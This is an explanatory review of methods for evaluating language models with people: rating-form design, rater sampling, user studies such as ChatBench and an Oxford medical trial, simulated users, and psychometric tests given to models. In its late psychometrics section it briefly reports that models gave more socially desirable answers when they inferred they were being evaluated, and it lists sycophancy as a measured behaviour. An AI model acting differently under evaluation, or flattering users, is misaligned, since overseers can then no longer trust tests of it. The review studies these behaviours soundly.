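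More recent papers have many of the same gaps. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts. Where papers gave the figures, the medians were three raters and 170 rated texts. About half included the guidelines given to raters, 35% mentioned a recruitment platform and 6% described filtering out poor-quality answers. More than half reported seven or fewer of 20 basic details, even though any mention counted. Like Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, this review is better evidence of what researchers reported than of what they did.

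### Changing only the form

Kern and colleagues isolated the effect of an evaluation's design, which comparing flawed experiments can't do because they differ in too many other ways. They asked 917 people in the United States to label up to 50 tweets each, from a set of 3,000, for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and each person was randomly assigned one of five versions of the form, which differed only in how they arranged the two questions. Every tweet received three labels for each question in each version.

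| Version | Arrangement | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

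People using version D found a quarter more hate speech than those using version A. If the university measured last year's chatbot with version A and this year's with version D, it could conclude that the new chatbot was more hateful even if the two behaved identically.

Raters using version A applied the fewest labels of both kinds, possibly because they could save effort by ticking one box and moving on. Kern and colleagues suspect this form is the most common, since it needs the fewest clicks. In versions D and E, raters found less of whichever kind of language they looked for second, which would fit with tiredness, but the order made almost no difference to offensive language in versions B and C. The experiment shows that the arrangement affects the labels, but it doesn't establish why. The researchers deliberately included tweets on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the effect may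 be smaller for clearer cases.

They then trained copies of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. They tested each copy on the labels from all five versions combined, using balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets. For offensive language, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.772 with training labels from version A to 0.802 with labels from version C. On another measure of performance, the version that supplied the test labels mattered more than the version that supplied the training labels. This result is more worrying for anyone evaluating models, because the same classifier can look better or worse depending on which form was used to collect the test labels.

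### From training data to evaluation

Two survey methodologists from that team, Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, developed the wider argument with the NLP researcher Barbara Plank in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024). They point out that few machine learning researchers are trained in data collection. Better training data lead to better models, so developers would benefit from what survey researchers know about designing questions and choosing respondents. Their argument covers both labels and people's feedback on a model's outputs.

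The advice about wording, order, effort and documentation applies almost unchanged to evaluation, because raters behave the same way whether their answers train a model or test it. Errors may do more harm in evaluation than in training. Random mistakes in training labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples, and developers can discover the remaining damage by testing the model. When the ratings are the test, developers may have no other way to discover that they are wrong.

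Better ratings measure a chatbot more accurately, and may well show that it is worse than it seemed. They don't guarantee a better model, because somebody still has to improve the chatbot.

### Whose ratings count

Whether it matters who the raters are depends on the question. If three raters check a university's exam date and disagree, at least one has made a mistake. But raters judging whether a reply about a political protest is fair may disagree because their values differ. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for telling whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared answer or a different valid answer for different people. Combining the labels makes sense when there is a shared answer, but otherwise a single average can hide important differences between raters.

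Suppose chatbot A writes idiomatic English and chatbot B writes plainly. Of the students who grew up speaking English, 70% prefer A. Of the others, only 35% do. If s is the share of native speakers among the raters, the overall share who prefer A is

0.70·s + 0.35·(1 − s).

| Native speakers among raters | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (an online panel) | 63% | 37% |
| 43% | 50% | 50% |
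| 30% (the university) | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The panel would choose A and the university's students would choose B, although nobody has changed their mind.

Eckman (2024) lists three ways to deal with this kind of selection bias. A team can recruit more varied raters, train raters to label in the same way, or weight their answers to match a population. Training suits questions with a shared answer, but it would be a mistake for the choice between A and B, because teaching everyone to prefer the same style would remove the difference the university needs to know about.

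Weighting works only if the team has recorded who its raters are. If the panel had 80 native speakers and 20 others, the team could match the university's mix by counting each native speaker as 0.375 of a person and each of the others as 3.5, which would bring A down to 45.5%. But 20 people would then supply 70% of the result, so the 100 raters would give only about as much precision as 39 drawn at random from the university. The 95% interval would run from roughly 31% to 60%, too wide to tell which chatbot the students prefer. Weighting also assumes that the 20 people on the panel resemble the university's non-native speakers, and it cannot correct for a group with no raters.

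In a keynote, Eckman (2025) presented a related method, population-aligned instance replication, which adjusts a set of labels to reflect the make-up of a population. She named two open questions: how to use weights when training a model, and which population to weight to. Evaluators can largely ignore the first because they only need a weighted average, but they still have to choose a population. The university might weight to all its students, weight to those likely to use the chatbot, or weight each group equally so that the majority doesn't outvote the rest. It could also report the 70% and the 35% separately and leave the choice to whoever is buying the chatbot.

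For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues collected ratings of conversations with language models, concentrating on value-laden and culturally controversial topics where people were likely to disagree. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from diverse places and backgrounds, including two samples designed to match the UK and US censuses. Participants described their background and what they wanted from language models, and the researchers linked each rating to the person's pseudonymous profile. Other researchers can reweight the ratings to match a different population, which is impossible when a paper reports only that its raters agreed.

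A sample can match the census on the characteristics that researchers chose and still not be a random sample of the country. For example, people who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and sex. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* also provides little evidence about people who would talk to a chatbot in a language other than English.

### What a small budget can buy

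A developer who tests a new version every week can't recruit 1,500 people each time, but can reduce much of the measurement error cheaply. Eckman (2025), in slides for a December talk, advises teams to write instructions at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, simplify the form, and test both before using them. For the university, a test could mean watching five students rate ten replies and asking them what they thought "helpful" meant. Splitting a double-barrelled question adds no cost, nor does showing chatbot A's reply first to half the raters and B's first to the other half, so that a preference for whichever comes first cancels out. A team that has to use an imperfect form can at least keep it the same every week.

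Pretesting is standard in survey research, but *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a review of work on stories, poems and similar texts, found no paper that had done it.

Documentation also takes little effort. Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their own study into a paragraph, which they offer as a template. In that paragraph, they report their coders' agreement on yes/no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but in their methods section they report 81% and 0.51. The discrepancy doesn't affect their findings, but it suggests that even researchers writing about careful reporting should check their numbers a final time.

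Calculating the necessary sample size in advance takes a few minutes, but none of the 284 papers in their review mentioned doing so. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a preference for one chatbot at the usual 5% significance level. If 55% of people really prefer it, the team needs about 780 independent comparisons. With only 170, the median number of rated texts in the review, about 61% of people would have to prefer it for the team to have the same chance. If three people made all 170 comparisons, the team would get less information than from 170 independent ones, because each person's judgements tend to resemble one another. The calculation can also save money by showing that a planned study is too small to be worth running.

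A team can't use any of this to learn what people outside its sample think. If the university wants to claim that its students prefer B, or that no large group finds the chatbot offensive, it needs a sample of its students with enough people in each group. It could survey such a sample once a year and use a small panel in between, provided the groups had ranked the chatbots in the same order. If they hadn't, the panel would need members from each group.

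Many teams now use a judge model for weekly scoring and human ratings to check the judge. This saves money but makes the human ratings more important, since any bias in them could affect which judge a team chooses and, through it, thousands of scores. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used ratings this way.

Asking language models to play different respondents would be cheaper still. *Answering the persona, not the person*, by Kumagae and Kaneko, tested this on two US social surveys by measuring how far each real respondent's set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. All six models left some real people without a close match. In the main version of the test, the models did worse than a simple program that drew each answer at random according to how often people had given it, ignoring any connection between answers.

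## What do studies of people using language models show that benchmarks miss?

Raters usually judge replies to questions that somebody else wrote. A student using a university's chatbot has to decide what to ask, work out whether the reply is right, and choose whether to try again. HCI researchers study this whole process, including what users want to do, how much effort it takes, when they trust the system, and what the person and the model achieve together. A benchmark can't measure any of this because no user takes part.

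The main experiments so far used models released in 2024 or earlier. Their results show how far a model's own score can differ from what people achieve with it, but people can't use them to choose a chatbot today because those models are obsolete.

### When users and raters prefer different models

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) proposed a framework called HALIE for planning studies of people using language models. An evaluator can measure only the final output or also the process that led to it. The judgement can come from an outsider or from the person using the system, and it can concern quality or preference. These choices give eight combinations, and a standard benchmark covers just one, the quality of the final output as judged by an outsider.

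To capture the process, HALIE stores an interaction trace,

(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …,

where each s is the state of the system, mainly the text on the screen, and each a is what the user does next. If a student types a question, deletes half of it, sends the rest and then edits the reply, the trace contains every step.

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 records of crowdworkers using language models for five tasks. They compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with Jumbo, a model from AI21 Labs. Two of the GPT-3 versions, TextDavinci and the smaller TextBabbage, had been trained to follow instructions, while the third, Davinci, had not.

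In one task, 39 people corrected the models' summaries of news articles. Independent raters found 89% of TextBabbage's original summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's, and also rated TextBabbage's the most relevant. A developer with only these ratings would probably have chosen TextBabbage. But participants found TextDavinci more helpful, and they changed about 12 words per summary with it, compared with 16 with TextBabbage. TextBabbage tended to copy long passages from the article, which may have kept its summaries accurate but left more to rewrite.

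Users' opinions can mislead too. Another 350 people spent half an hour on a crossword with one of the models, then rated it from 1 to 5:

| Model | Letters correct | Fluency | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 63% | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| TextBabbage | 47% | 3.14 | 2.27 |
| Davinci | 55% | 2.26 | 1.92 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 2.30 | 2.20 |

People found TextBabbage much more fluent than Davinci or Jumbo, but they got no more letters right with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook confident, fluent misinformation for help. On one of the five puzzles, people did worse with TextDavinci even though they were more likely to call it helpful.

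In a quiz with 342 participants, TextBabbage on its own answered the nutrition questions least accurately of the four models. Yet people using it did as well on those questions as people using TextDavinci, and better than people using the other two models. This is weaker evidence because there were only six nutrition questions. Lee and colleagues also say such reversals were in the minority, so someone choosing a model from benchmark scores would often have chosen well.

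Participants also learned as they went. They asked fewer outright questions and more often pasted in the answer options. One person using Davinci found that typing "cancer is caused by..." worked better than asking what causes cancer. A benchmark with a fixed prompt leaves out this learning, so it may underrate a model that people quickly learn to use.

### Turning a benchmark into conversations

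In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested the same idea on a much larger set of 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from the MMLU benchmark. They recruited 650 people for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Some participants tried each of the nine themselves before asking the chatbot, while others could ask it straight away. Everyone earned a small bonus for correct answers.

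Tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 for those who tried the question themselves first. A university that saw only the benchmark would conclude that GPT-4o was far better. If it knew the lead was only 5 to 9 points in use, it might reasonably prefer to run Llama, the smaller model, on its own computers and keep students' questions private.

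GPT-4o lost much of its lead because people often didn't ask the benchmark's questions. The user more or less repeated the question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations, though another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations and may have made some errors. Others asked something related but ambiguous, such as a mathematics problem with a necessary number missing. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it had given a wrong answer or no clear one, so in most of these failures the user had no correct answer from GPT-4o to accept or reject.

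People using a model were also sometimes more accurate than the model alone. With Llama, they were more accurate on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 57%. Users sometimes noticed Llama's mistakes, and Llama made more of them than GPT-4o did.

The participants who tried each question first also provide evidence about trust. With a chatbot's help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. If those rates applied to everyone, a person who got a share p of questions right alone would get

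0.90·p + 0.54·(1 − p)

right with help. Someone who scored 50% alone would rise to 72%, but someone who scored 90% would fall to about 86%. The rates probably do vary, since people who know a subject well may be better at spotting a bad reply. A university could check this by reporting the two rates separately for strong and weak students.

Some of the difference between benchmark scores and users' results came from the answer format. Many leaderboards require a model to answer with a single letter, and scores obtained that way differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely and then extracted the chosen option, the average difference fell to 10 points. Benchmark developers could therefore remove about half the discrepancy without recruiting participants, but they would still have trouble predicting which questions users would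 get right. The correlation between the models' free-text accuracy and users' accuracy on individual questions was about 0.45, when it should have been around 0.9 if the two measured the same thing.

### The Oxford medical trial

MMLU questions are already complete, whereas a person asking about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention. A randomised trial led by Oxford researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested whether chatbots help people do this. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

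Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them without participants. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of the models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. People using a model identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

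On their own, the models named the condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance, in only 56.3%. People using the models chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. A benchmark that asked only for the name of the condition would have overstated how useful the models were, even before patients used them.

The researchers studied about 30 conversations closely. One user described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording as one of three problems. The other two are that users often didn't know what information to give and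 that they struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

HCI researchers have long used the term "gulf of execution" for users' difficulty in working out how to get a system to do what they want, and Ziems and colleagues apply it to language models. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training teaches a model to continue the text it has, not to detect what is missing from it, which could explain why chatbots don't resolve this difficulty themselves. If that is right, a chatbot that asked about missing symptoms should help, but the trial didn't test this.

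The participants were acting out written scenarios, so real patients could do better or worse. Someone with a real headache knows how bad it feels, but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well. The trial supports the university's recommendation to test medical chatbots with users before release. It provides weaker support for the claim by the trial's lead doctor that AI "just isn't ready" to take on the role of a physician, because current models are much stronger than the three it tested.

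Better models might close the gap. Lee and colleagues speculated that it was already narrowing because companies had begun to tune models for chat. But GPT-4o was tuned for chat, and the gap in identifying conditions was still about 60 points in the Oxford trial. A newer model may be better at drawing out symptoms, but a higher medical exam score wouldn't show that.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on deciding how urgently patients need care. Five models scored 70.1% on average when they were given realistic patient messages and weren't forced to choose from a list, compared with 63.6% in the other format. As in ChatBench, the test caused part of what looked like a fault in the models. But the experiment used prepared messages instead of patients, so it can't show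 whether people now get more from these models than Oxford's participants did. The Oxford team plans to run a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time.

### People change their minds while grading

In all these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what counted as a good result. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied people who had to decide for themselves. They built EvalGen, a program that helps developers check a model's outputs automatically. It suggests criteria and writes several possible tests for each, either as code or as prompts for a judge model. The developer marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that agree best with those marks.

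Shankar and colleagues asked nine people who built products with language models to try a tool for testing model answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out and described well-known people and things in 100 tweets, and each participant spent up to 40 minutes setting up tests for its answers while thinking aloud. Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers call "criteria drift".

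Some participants added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. At the end, participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how well EvalGen's tests matched their own grades, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 6.

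A benchmark's developers usually set the criteria in advance. Under the original rule about proper nouns, they would have failed answers that these two participants had come to accept. If a judge model had disagreed with the participants' later grades, the developers might have blamed the model, even though the participants had changed their minds.

Changing the grading rule halfway through can be just as misleading. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 list only proper nouns, 25 list mostly proper nouns, and 15 do neither. The strict rule passes 60 and the relaxed rule passes 85. If a team grades chatbot A strictly and relaxes the rule before grading chatbot B, B will score 25 points higher even if the two give identical answers.

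One solution is to grade a trial batch, settle the criteria, and then grade everything again, much as psychologists try out a questionnaire before the main survey. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to whatever a model produces. They compare this with courts, which keep meeting cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. They may be right, but a 40-minute session can't show what would happen after a week. Even if criteria never settle, a team can keep its comparisons fair by saving old outputs and regrading them whenever the criteria change.

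### How HCI researchers evaluate language models now

CHI, the largest HCI conference, published 282 papers in 2024 that mentioned language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Experiential Context*, Dierk, Healey and Dogan (2025) examined 23 papers from 2023 and 2024 whose titles mentioned language models. They distinguished between evaluating outputs (which the model writes alone), artifacts (which people make with its help) and experiences. For a story-writing tool, these would be the model's suggestions, the finished story, and what the process was like for the writer.

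Twenty of the 23 papers evaluated experiences, and 13 combined more than one approach. Only three used automatic text metrics such as BLEU. Dierk and colleagues had searched for papers that mentioned such metrics, so their use is probably even rarer at CHI as a whole. The survey is a work in progress and covers only 23 of the 72 papers they had collected.

One of the 23 papers, which tested a tool for thinking up research questions, shows why it helps to combine approaches. One version of the tool made people feel more creative, but the questions produced with another version were rated as more creative. A team's choice between the two would have depended on whether it used only a questionnaire about the experience or only ratings of the questions.

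Dierk and colleagues also found that HCI researchers tended to test a single model and that some didn't publish their prompts, habits that NLP researchers would criticise. When users like such a system, readers can't tell whether to credit the interface, the model or a lucky prompt. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a larger set of 153 papers and classified what HCI researchers use language models for and which limitations they acknowledge.

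Measuring users' experience also leaves out everyone who isn't a user. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. Patients don't use the model, but an error in the notes could affect their treatment. A study of the doctors might find that they like the tool and save time, without showing whether patients are safer. Besides experiments, Ziems and colleagues recommend qualitative research and participatory methods, which involve the people affected in designing the system.

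### Small samples and one-off tasks

NLP researchers can fairly object that many user studies are too small. How much this matters depends on the claim. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A study with nine participants has an 87% chance of including at least one person who encounters a problem that affects a fifth of users, so a small study is a good way to find common problems. The chance falls to 17% for a problem that affects 2% of users, so a university that wanted to rule out rare but dangerous medical advice would need far more participants.

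Small studies also give poor estimates of how common something is. Five of Shankar and colleagues' nine participants wanted to add new criteria while grading. Even if the nine had been a random sample of developers, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%, and they had in fact answered a Twitter post inviting people interested in the problem. The study still shows that criteria drift happens, which was enough to challenge the assumption that graders start with fixed criteria.

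HALIE, ChatBench and the Oxford trial show that studies can include several hundred people, and this needn't be very expensive. ChatBench's 650 participants received a base payment of $5 each, or $3,250 in total, for a comparison of only two models. Comparing ten models with the same number of people per model would take 3,250 people and $16,250 in base payments, and the team would have to recruit again for every new release. People recruited a year later may also be more used to chatbots, which could make a newer model appear better. To check for this, researchers would have to retest an old model alongside the new one, if the company still offered it.

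Studies that used different tasks are even harder to compare. *Sphere* (2025) proposes a standard card on which researchers record what they evaluated, how, with whom, when, and how they checked that the evaluation was valid. The card is based on a review of 39 systems that combine people and AI, drawn from HCI and NLP papers. If researchers used it, readers could see why two studies disagreed, but they still couldn't put a crossword score and a medical decision on the same scale. Teams would have to repeat each other's tasks to do that, and Lee and colleagues have made this easier by publishing their interfaces and traces.

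### Can a language model play the user?

Instead of recruiting people, many developers have a second language model play the user. They give it a goal, such as changing a flight, and it talks to the system until the goal is met or it ends the conversation. Developers can run thousands of these conversations overnight, but the results are useful only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a project for testing this, pointed out that no benchmark existed for checking it systematically.

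Chang and colleagues could check it because they had conversations with real people about the same questions. They gave GPT-4o an MMLU question and told it to get the answer from a chatbot. They then trained a copy of it on real conversations about 237 of their questions, and tested both versions on the other 159. The table shows how well each method's accuracy on a question correlated with the accuracy of real users:

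| Method | Real users of GPT-4o | Real users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, single letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted how well people would do less accurately than a free-text test, in which the chatbot answers with no user. The simulator rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated their performance. Training improved the predictions a lot, but for Llama they were only slightly better than those from the free-text test.

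Simulated users also seem to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer across the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests. The simulators were overly cooperative, wrote in much the same style as one another, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback, whereas people's judgements varied across eight aspects of quality.

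Clear, patient simulated customers can distort rankings as well as scores, as bias in human ratings can, because they help an agent that handles vague requests badly more than one that handles them well. The Oxford trial suggests how serious this could be, since many participants did not mention every relevant symptom, and a simulated patient that volunteered them all would remove that problem.

Making user simulators more varied may bring their behaviour closer to that of real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and found a large gap despite the variety of simulators. The simulators missed some human behaviours and produced others that people don't show. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap.

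For now, simulated users are better suited to finding faults than to estimating how well people will do. If an agent fails with a patient, articulate simulated customer, it will probably fail with an impatient person too, and the developer can fix the fault before paying anyone to test it. Success with a simulated customer is much weaker evidence that the agent will succeed with people. Lee and colleagues recommend running an evaluation with people at least once, to learn which automatic measures agree with its results. That evaluation may need to be repeated if the chatbot changes. Chang and colleagues tested their trained simulator on new questions, but only with the two chatbots whose conversations it had learned from, so its accuracy with other chatbots is unknown.

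## Can psychological tests made for people measure language models?

In the studies so far, people either judged a language model's output or worked with it. Some researchers instead give the model personality questionnaires, opinion surveys, reasoning puzzles or theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether someone keeps track of what other people believe. A university could ask its chatbot to rate 300 statements such as "I worry about things" from 1 (inaccurate) to 5 (accurate) and have a personality profile within minutes, but it would then have to work out whether the profile meant anything.

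### What a score means in people

A person's score on a psychological test can support predictions about things the test didn't cover because the developers tried the questions out on people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a personality test. The developers choose a population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, collect answers from a sample, and check that the answers rise and fall together as their theory predicts. Outside that population, the same answers may mean something else. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

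Exams depend on similar assumptions. A person who knows enough law to pass the bar exam is unlikely to make up court cases, so the exam doesn't need to test for that. A language model can do well on legal questions and still invent cases. A US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited cases that a model had invented.

Psychologists have a formal condition for moving a test from one group to another, called measurement invariance:

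F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where X stands for the answers, ξ (xi) for the trait, g for the group and F for the probability distribution of the answers. Two equally outgoing people should be equally likely to agree with "I like to go to parties", whether they live in Boston or San Francisco. In practice, researchers estimate how strongly each question is related to the trait in each group and compare the results. If a statement about parties is closely related to extraversion in people but not in models, a model's answer to it is poor evidence of extraversion.

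### Early results in favour

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on experiments from cognitive psychology. It often did as well as people on short written problems, but small changes to a problem could make its answers much worse. Serapio-García and colleagues gave models a questionnaire for the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To get varied answers, they put descriptions of different people in the prompts. They then checked whether the answers were consistent and whether they agreed with those on a second Big Five questionnaire. They judged the results reliable and valid for larger models tuned to follow instructions, and found that the personality described in a prompt also showed in the text the model then wrote.

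*MindShift* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. Cronbach's alpha was around 0.8 for most models, about the same as for people. When prompts described a strong tendency, large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The MMPI's built-in check for inconsistent answers also identified models with unusable profiles.

These checks are sensible, but instruction following could also explain their results. A model that follows instructions well should give anxious answers when a prompt describes an anxious person, and those answers are weak evidence of how it behaves without the prompt.

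### Agreeing with opposite statements

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with 1,015,342 people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. Such questionnaires usually include reverse-keyed items, statements that someone high in the trait should reject. A consistent extravert agrees with "I am extraverted" and disagrees with "I am introverted", but the models often agreed with both. The researchers measured this inconsistency as the gap between scores on the two kinds of item, after flipping the scale for the reverse-keyed ones. The gap was close to 0 on average for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of people, which is high but not unusual.

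The researchers then had each model complete another questionnaire 100 times in each of several set-ups. In people, its 60 items fall into five clear groups, one per trait. None of the models produced this pattern in any set-up, so the test failed the invariance condition.

Those models are now obsolete, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined the same problem in 56 models, including GPT-5.4. They describe each answer as

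x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error,

where m is the middle of the scale, θ the trait and b the respondent's response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. The key k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. Half the difference between the two average answers, added to m, therefore estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus m, estimates the bias.

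Suppose a person and a chatbot take a neuroticism test with as many items like "I worry about things" as reverse-keyed ones like "I keep my cool". The person gives the worry items a 4 and the cool items a 2, and the chatbot gives everything a 4:

| | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, worry items | 4 | 4 |
| Average answer, cool items | 2 | 4 |
| Neuroticism from worry items alone | 4 | 4 |
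| Neuroticism from cool items alone (6 minus the answer) | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated trait | 4 | 3 |
| Estimated bias | 0 | +1 |

A test with only worry items would find the two equally neurotic. The cool items act as a control and show that the chatbot's answers contain no information about neuroticism. Even so, its combined score of 3 would look normal, since average human scores on one such test run from 2.89 to 3.66 depending on the trait. A researcher who compared only the totals could report that the chatbot had a human-like personality. Five of the 56 models actually gave the same answer to all 300 items.

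Meyer and colleagues correlated the two averages across respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. If both averages vary equally, a correlation of r means that bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the researchers' own estimates were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

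The models clustered near the middle of the scales. If the test had few real differences to find because companies train their models to be pleasant and calm, the models should have clustered towards the agreeable and calm ends.

Response bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, including tasks that involve choices between lotteries. Among models, the average correlation between a test's items fell almost in a straight line as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). The correlation averaged 0.61 on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items and about zero on balanced tests. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, which psychologists would normally call excellent. An alpha of 0.8, like the one in *MindShift*, therefore isn't good evidence of a trait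 until someone has separated the trait from the bias.

The newer results partly confirm the 2023 finding. Models still respond more to the direction of the scale than to the statement, but some tend to disagree, so "agree bias" is no longer accurate. Among the 46 open models, larger ones were hardly less biased. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The paper's claim that psychological profiles are artefacts of the test is well supported for open models, but ten models are too few to be sure about the best commercial ones.

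Balanced items also can't remove every distortion. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research by Salecha and colleagues, who found that models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that they were being evaluated. Such a model would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm person would, so Meyer and colleagues' method would count this pattern as a trait.

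### Changing the wording and the order

Researchers have also changed details of the tests that shouldn't matter. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, tried three prompts with the same meaning and reversed the answer options, and both changes affected the scores. In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models questions from a US census survey. The models favoured certain positions and letters, such as "A", and when the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers were close to random. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely than when they had to choose an option.

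People's answers also change with wording, such as when a question about cigarette advertisements uses "forbid" instead of "allow", so some sensitivity doesn't disqualify a test. In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models' answers shift in the same ways as people's and found that they generally don't. Decades of research on how people react to wording may therefore not apply to models used in place of survey respondents.

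These experiments mostly used older models. Meyer and colleagues varied the order of the options, whether earlier questions stayed in the prompt, and how they extracted the answers. In all ten combinations, reliability depended on the share of reverse-keyed items, so the response bias isn't caused by one particular prompt.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A questionnaire that works differently in models than in people might still be useful if it predicts what models do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models and four tasks: a risky card game, giving in to others' opinions (sycophancy), stating confidence honestly, and associating social groups with stereotypes. It compared Big Five statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with questions about the particular task, such as whether the model intended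 to flip cards carefully in the card game.

The Big Five traits did not predict behaviour. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction. This is less damning than it seems, because broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above 0.20 in people either. The task-specific questions predicted behaviour much better when the model answered them earlier in the same conversation. The correlations were 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. For stereotypes the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models whose answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped responses. The researchers had predicted this negative correlation from studies of people, but a university that relied on the self-reports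 to choose a chatbot would still have picked the most stereotyped one.

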